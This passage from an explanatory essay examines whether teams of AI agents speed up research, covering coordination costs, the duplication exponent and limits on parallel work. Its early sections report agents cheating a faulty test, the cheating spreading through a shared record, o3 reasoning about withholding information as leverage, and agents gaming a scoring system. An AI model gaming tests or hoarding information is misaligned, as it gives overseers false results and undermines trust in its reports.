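Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information but was bad at the rest of the game. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it could count on getting answers, but rarely gave them. In about 39% of its private reasoning entries, o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", even though an agent gained nothing by holding information back. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such entries.

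The experiment does not fully separate unwillingness to share from difficulty handling messages. In the normal game, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received, but it did much worse when a program sent them. It may have been overwhelmed by the number of messages rather than unwilling to share.

Two simple remedies increased output. Telling agents to ask for what they need, send what others ask for and submit immediately doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Paying agents a bonus for sharing, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum.

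The effect of the bonus suggests that o3's loss was closer to an incentive cost than a coordination cost, even though every agent had the same model and the same instructions. Copies of a model therefore may not work toward the same goal. But copying doesn't always cause this problem, since copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared readily.

### Cheating that spreads

Communication can also spread cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw the record also cheated. Most of these agents would not have cheated without seeing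 a teammate's work, although copies can make correlated errors even when they work separately.

Agents continued to cheat even when a reviewer rejected cheats. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one test, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

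The problem also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Unusually, every honest solution failed the test, which gave the agents a strong reason to look for another way to pass. In research, though, a method that produces impressive but false results could spread through a shared record in much the same way.

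### Where agent teams have succeeded

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the best-documented success in research, an Anthropic experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies did better when they had different starting points. They worked on the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker model that makes mistakes. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

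Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, where it proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

The comparison with people was unequal. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have spent about 110 hours on the problem, and they tuned earlier methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to cheat, for instance by changing one prediction at a time to see which label raised the score.

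The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding problems, so the agents had not merely exploited the original data. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's full-scale training system, it produced no clear improvement.

The experiment is good evidence that a team of agents can make progress on a real research problem, but it doesn't show how much the team lost to coordination, because Wen and colleagues don't report a test of a single agent working for the same total time. A single agent working around the clock would have needed about 33 days to put in 800 hours. If it would have needed all that time to reach the same score, the team lost nothing to coordination and saved four weeks. If it would have needed only 400 hours, half of the team's effort was wasted.

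During development, agents reportedly did best when each had a copy of all the findings in its own workspace. Searching a central database by keyword worked less well because an agent had to know what to look for. A fixed sequence of steps also did worse than letting the agents plan their own work. These lessons did not come from full-scale tests.

In software, a clear structure can make a team competitive with a single agent. Wu and colleagues built a team modelled on Brooks's surgical team, in which specialists support one person in charge. A coordinator divided the work among agents with different roles, and the agents communicated mostly through it. On five web applications, the team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier system of agents with different roles. But it used four times as many tokens, so the improvement may have come from doing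 more work rather than better organization.

In a separate comparison with Claude Code, a single coding agent, the structured team completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82%. They used about the same number of tokens. The team took 215 seconds on average and Claude Code took 160, so dividing the work did not save time. The comparison covered only five applications, so the difference in completion rate could easily be due to chance.

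### What makes a task suitable for a team

In the alignment experiment, a program scored each method, so checking results did not depend on the agents' own judgement. A computer can likewise verify formal proofs in mathematics. With this kind of checking, an agent can use another agent's result without repeating the work. Automatic checking is not enough, however, because agents may find ways to raise a score without solving the problem, as some of Anthropic's did.

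A team's success also depends on how its members' work is combined. The nine alignment agents were all searching for a good method, and the team succeeded if any of them found one. In the split-data problems, one missing or mistaken piece could keep the whole team from getting the right answer.

Agents can be much less reliable when a project needs only one of them to succeed than when it needs all of them to. Suppose nine agents each have a 20% chance of finding a method that works. If their attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. But if a project has nine parts and needs all of them, there is only a 39% chance that it works, even if each agent has a 90% chance of getting its part right. Testing each part before combining them would raise the 39% figure, and the 87% figure would be lower if the agents tended to fail on the same attempts.

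Some research can be divided among copies of an agent, such as trying a hundred training methods or searching for a counterexample. Finding out why an experiment gives strange results is more like the Minecraft tasks, because each observation changes what to try next. The gains in financial analysis show that dividing the work can help even when agents cannot check the final answer automatically, as long as the parts are separate and a coordinator can combine them.

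### Whether better models coordinate better

These experiments don't clearly show whether coordination costs shrink as models improve. In the equal-budget study, more capable models did better in every arrangement, and Kim and colleagues found no sign that capability changed the effect of a team's efficiency. But they used one average overhead figure for each kind of team, whatever the model, so their analysis could not have shown whether stronger models waste fewer turns.

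Models need some general ability to benefit from working in a group. The small models in the discussion experiment got worse with every increase in group size, while the large ones benefited at first. It is unclear whether ability beyond that level makes models coordinate better. In the split-data experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at every team size, but its success rate fell by 69% between teams of 2 and teams of 50, about as much as that of the weakest model, Qwen3-Next, which fell by 70%. GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 85%. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its results in the sharing game, though with eight models they could have detected only a strong one.

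Training may matter as much as general ability. The newest models in these studies, those in Vaid's experiments, behaved very differently from one another, although those experiments measured cheating rather than lost time. Developers could train models to share information, recognize when they have enough of it and warn colleagues about mistakes. Simple instructions and small bonuses had large effects in the sharing game, which suggests that some of the losses would be easy to reduce.

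Better models can also make teams less useful for a given task, even if coordination costs stay the same, because they leave less for a team to add. In financial analysis, the Google and Anthropic models succeeded 28% of the time alone, and a centralized team raised their success rates by 164% and 127%, respectively. OpenAI's models succeeded 47% of the time alone, and a centralized team raised their success rate by 70%. Teams would still be useful in research, because there will still be problems that a single agent can't solve or would take too long to finish.

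None of these experiments measured coordination costs in the strongest models of late 2026, and none let agents exchange internal representations as Patel imagines. A good test would give the same long research projects to single agents and to teams of different sizes, and repeat this with each new generation of models. It would record the quality of the results, the total computation used and the time taken. If the gap between a team's output and the combined output of its members working alone narrowed with each generation, that would be direct evidence for the fourth premise.

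## How many researchers can usefully work at once

Even with perfect coordination, a large enough team would run out of useful things to do at the same time. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising experiments, and ten researchers each pick one at random without consulting each other. On average they will run only 6.5 different experiments, because some will choose the same one. A shared list would remove this coordination cost. But if the laboratory hires ten more people, half the staff will have nothing new to do even with a perfect list. The limit is the number of promising experiments, so copies of an AI would face it too.

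Trammell points out that a factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as much of the same product. But two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one would, because anyone can use an idea once it exists. The main benefit of the repeat is that it may catch a mistake.

Some tasks also have to wait for others. A researcher can't analyse an experiment before it ends, however well she communicates with her colleagues. If duplication and waiting cause most of the losses in large groups, AI researchers could avoid every coordination cost and still gain little from adding more researchers.

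### The duplication exponent

Economists usually summarize the losses from working in parallel with one number, the *duplication exponent* λ. It comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this version to AI research:

yearly improvement in technology = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

*R* is the amount of research, *A* is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The effective research effort is R^λ. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the effort if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers provide about 32 times the effort. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more effort each further 1% improvement in technology takes.

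Both exponents can lower output per researcher, one because researchers duplicate each other's work and the other because ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are used up. A scientist working alone would face only the second problem.

The value of λ affects how we explain the slowdown in chip research, where the number of researchers rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at the same rate. If λ is 1, harder ideas explain the whole 18-fold fall in output per researcher. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers supplied only 4.2 times the effort, so losses from working in parallel and harder ideas would each explain a 4.2-fold fall. That loss from working in parallel is much larger than lost time could account for, since time spent on meetings and messages would at most have halved output per person.

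Growth data can't show which value of λ is right, because a low λ with a low β can fit the same history as a high λ with a high β. Tadepalli notes that data on AI progress can reveal ratios that combine λ with the other exponents, but not λ itself.

Even a reliable estimate of λ would not show how much groups lose to coordination, because the exponent reflects anything that makes the thousandth researcher less useful than the first, including repeated work, waiting, poor communication and weaker recruits. AI researchers might avoid some of these losses but not others.

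### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6. It simulates a *software intelligence explosion*, a period of rapid progress in which AI does all AI research and improves its own software without needing more computer chips. At the start, a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much thinking.

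The simulation also assumes that half of software progress comes from thinking and half from computing power for experiments. Because the computing power stays fixed, multiplying the effective amount of thinking by 100 would speed up progress only 10 times. The effects of numbers and speed are:

- Thirty times as many researchers speed up progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8 times.
- Thirty times faster thinking speeds up progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5 times.

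Speed helps more because a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate anyone else's work. Together, the two changes speed up progress about 15 times. If the company had used the whole 900-fold increase for extra copies at human speed, the same formula would give a speedup of only 7.7 times, compared with 30 times if it had used it all for speed.

If working in parallel caused no losses, λ would rise to 1 and the combined speed-up would rise from 15 to 30 times. A λ of 0.3 would lower the speed-up to about 9 times. These differences are large, but much smaller than one might expect from the 900-fold increase in thinking, because experiments still need computing power. After comparing this calculation with surveys and other estimates, Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

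The evidence for a λ of 0.6 is very weak. Forethought gives no data for it and says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence. If thinking still accounted for half of progress, Forethought's range for the combined effect of duplication and limited computing power would correspond to a λ from 0.3 to 1.2.

Forethought also leaves λ unchanged for AI, although it expects AIs to coordinate better than people because copies could share their internal activity instead of relying on language. It guesses that this could bring a 3-fold to 10-fold gain, but counts that gain towards how far AI software could eventually improve.

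### When duplication changes the forecast

A toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) helps show how duplication can stop progress from accelerating. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling takes three papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half. The first doubling took two months, so progress is speeding up.

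The example assumes that two AIs write twice as many papers as one. If λ were 0.5, two AIs would write only about 1.4 useful papers a month. The second doubling would take 2.1 months, and later ones would take longer still.

Actual forecasts are less vulnerable to this problem. They use the *returns to research effort*, or r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forecasters estimate r from the history of human research, which also involved duplicated work, so the estimate already includes some of these losses. But the estimate holds only if λ stays the same when the number of researchers grows far beyond anything in the historical data.

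*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a very different λ of 1.40, the average of central estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The table shows what different values of λ would mean.

| λ | Effort from twice as many researchers | Effort from 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 32 |
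| 0.6 | 1.5 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | about 16,000 |

A λ above 1 means that researchers make one another more productive, which is the opposite of duplication. That may happen in a small field, where newcomers bring missing skills, but it is hard to believe for a thousandfold increase in researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, which may have inflated the estimated returns to research. The estimates also measure research labour by the number of published authors, which can leave out people in neighbouring fields.

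The choice of λ also affects how soon progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared. Replacing their λ with 0.6, while keeping the same r, lengthens the time to about 37 months.

### Cloning a good researcher

λ should arguably be higher for AI than for people. A company that wants more human engineers has to hire from a limited pool of talent, so new recruits tend to be weaker than the people it already has. If it could clone its best engineer instead, every clone would be as good as the original. The clones would start with the same knowledge, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers already do. On this view, a hundred clones could do nearly a hundred times as much work as one, and λ would be close to 1.

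Sceptics accept that a few clones might be that useful but expect the gains to shrink as the company adds more. A company staffed entirely by clones would have one person's blind spots and biases. Sceptics also argue that quality matters more than quantity in research, and that asking five copies of a chatbot for ideas does not make them five times as good. Supporters reply that a company would give its clones different tasks instead of having them all repeat one.

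If weaker recruits partly explain why human research scales badly, copying a strong AI removes that part of the loss. But λ could still be well below 1, because good researchers can choose the same experiment or wait for the same result, and copies may be especially likely to have the same ideas. Giving copies different tasks helps only while there are enough worthwhile tasks. The λ for AI could therefore be higher or lower than for people, and no study has measured both under the same conditions.

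### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much extra workers can speed up a job when some of its steps have to happen in sequence. If a share *s* of the job is sequential and *n* workers divide the rest equally, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Suppose a project would take one researcher 10 months and 40% of the work is sequential. Two researchers would finish in 7 months, ten in 4.6 months and a hundred in just over 4. The project would take at least 4 months however many researchers worked on it, so the greatest possible speed-up is 2.5 times.

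The formula assumes that workers divide and combine their work at no cost, so none of this loss is a coordination cost. The formula is also inconsistent with a constant λ, because a λ of 0.5 would make ten thousand researchers a hundred times as fast as one, however much of the project was sequential.

*Critical steps* matter to large research programmes for the same reason. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers when a crash programme might be able to build human-level AI, notes that large resources are most useful when researchers can try several approaches at once. Trying several also lets the programme survive the failure of one. Money helps less when researchers have to solve problems in order, or when each test takes a long time, as it might if an AI had to learn in the physical world.

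In AI research, the clearest example of a long wait is training a new model, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that wait by improving an existing model instead, for example by giving it better tools. They can also shorten training by using more efficient methods. In an example from Forethought, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and developers use part of the gain to cut each run to a third of its length and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model.

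Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. That is plausible if each generation of AI finds ways to shorten the next training run. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because nobody knows how much these methods can shorten training.

### Trammell's limit on parallel work

Trammell argues that the standard growth models go wrong when the number of researchers becomes very large. The models allow for diminishing returns, but they imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. He gives the example of doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would need to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

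He therefore adds *parallelization technology* to the model, which includes anything that helps researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for managing teams of agents would let a project use more computing power. The effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers and computing power or the technology for using them in parallel.

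At any given time, parallelization technology therefore sets a *parallelization ceiling*, the most research effort a project can use productively. The table shows the effect of a ceiling of 100 researchers when λ is 0.5.

| Number of researchers | Effort without a ceiling | Effort with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

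With a ceiling of 100 researchers, a thousand researchers provide 10 times the effort of one, instead of the 32 times they would provide without it, and a million provide no more than a thousand. The two models give the same results up to 100 researchers, so data from groups below the ceiling can't show where it is.

This is a serious problem for forecasts. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the ceiling in the past, but automation could quickly change that. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Leading AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

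Chan and colleagues accept that the usual models may fail at such numbers. Economists have tested those models mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. The models also imply that infinite labour could produce infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible if some problems can only be solved after others.

#### Why a company can't try everything at once

Trammell shows that it is impossible, even in principle, to avoid the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once and choosing the best result. If each of a model's 10 trillion internal numbers could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Just storing them with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

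Researchers choose better experiments after seeing earlier results. Trammell identifies two obstacles to doing more of this work in parallel. First, some calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but do not necessarily shorten each run. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and decide who should work on what.

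#### Three possible outcomes

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as the research effort available, the ceiling doesn't matter and the usual forecasts still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
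- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth will not keep accelerating.

In the last case, AI progress might rise from 10% a year to 30% a year and stay there. That would be a large change, but not an explosion.

Trammell concedes that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, so automation could cause a large one-time jump in the ceiling. If the ceiling rose from 100 researchers to 10,000, a λ of 0.5 would imply ten times as much effective effort. But if the number of copies kept growing, it would eventually reach the new ceiling.

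The jump would also depend on what had previously limited the number of researchers who could usefully work at once. Better communication would help if researchers had been repeating one another's work, but not if they had all been waiting for the same training run. Even copies that exchanged internal representations, as Patel imagines, would have to wait for that run to finish.

The argument for a ceiling is convincing, but Trammell does not estimate how high it is. A ceiling of 10,000 AI researchers would soon matter, while one of a billion might not matter for years. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and argues only that current evidence is not enough to show when it will happen or whether the ceiling will delay it.

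### Experiments that could find the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and measuring their progress. The problem could be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see whether larger groups became useful.

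Keeping the time fixed helps separate two kinds of diminishing returns. A group's progress may slow from week to week because it has used up the easiest improvements. But if a thousand agents make little more progress than a hundred do in the same week, the problem is more likely to be the number of agents.

His accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests another approach, studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If the improvements work independently, different researchers could have discovered them at the same time, but if many help only when combined with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

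The experiment would need to control the supply of computing power. If every new agent came with its own chips, the test could not separate the benefit of more researchers from that of more experiments. If all the agents shared a fixed set of chips, they might run out of computing power before they ran out of ideas. Running both versions would show which limit the agents reached first.

Another useful experiment would compare a hundred agents working for one day with one agent working for a hundred days. The total working time would be the same, but the single agent could learn from every earlier result. If it did better than the group, the difference would measure everything lost by working in parallel. If better ways of sharing results removed most of that difference, coordination problems would have caused most of the loss.

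An estimate based on NanoGPT would probably be too optimistic for AI research in general. NanoGPT is quick to train, and a program can measure each improvement. Large models take months to train, and their developers often have to judge whether an improvement is useful. The agent experiments so far are no better a guide, because most of their tasks were short.

### Faster and better researchers

A limit on the number of researchers does not prevent each of them from working faster. Suppose the sequential 40% of the ten-month project is one month of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments. Researchers can divide the other six months of work, and faster thinking can speed it up.

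| Researchers | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at human speed | 10 months | 1.0 |
| 30 at human speed | 4.2 months | 2.4 |
| 1 thinking 30 times as fast | 3.2 months | 3.1 |
| 30 thinking 30 times as fast | 3.04 months | 3.3 |
| The same 30, with half as much waiting | 1.54 months | 6.5 |

One fast researcher finishes sooner than thirty at human speed, because speed also shortens the month of sequential thinking. Once the researchers are fast enough, experiments take up almost all the remaining time. The best way to save more time is then to need fewer or shorter experiments, which depends on judgement.

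In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies described a similar bottleneck in interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. They estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, although the company would do 900 times as much thinking.

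Most of them saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Small experiments would speed up more than large ones, because writing the code takes up a larger share of the total time. But some methods work only in large models, so small experiments can't always replace large ones.

They disagreed about how much improving judgement would help. One thought people were already good at choosing experiments, and that random variation in the results limited how much anyone could improve. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI could make much faster progress by choosing more of those. Avoiding subtle mistakes might also help, since researchers sometimes finish an experiment before realizing they asked the wrong question.

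One interviewee expected large gains from better coordination. The interviewee thought that executives slow the flow of information in human companies, that some employees do work of doubtful value, and that AIs with the same weights might avoid both problems. But the interviewee also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies already manage to run. If so, better coordination would save a lot of effort without producing many more breakthroughs.

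Five people are too few to settle the question, and Forethought found them through its own contacts, who probably expected faster progress than most researchers did. The answers also depended on the wording. According to Forethought's later simulation, the average estimate was 5 times when interviewers asked for the overall speed-up, but 14 times when they asked about each source of improvement separately.

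Better researchers may also be able to do things that no number of weaker ones could. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is wrong, counting AI copies misses an important part of what an improved AI adds.

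Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. More *capable* AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more *efficient* AI does more work with the same computing power. In the model, a software intelligence explosion needs both. If AI only becomes more efficient, people still have to do the tasks it can't, and those tasks eventually limit overall progress. Without efficiency gains, more capable AI has to spread a fixed amount of computing power over more and more tasks.

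When Tadepalli ran simulations based on recent AI progress, an explosion happened in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. So the number of researchers would still matter if researchers got better, because even very capable AI would need enough computing power to do all its work.

But the model doesn't include a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. If AI research reached such a limit, developers could gain more by using efficiency improvements to make each AI think faster than by running more copies. Hardware would limit this speedup, because some calculations within a single AI must also be done in sequence.
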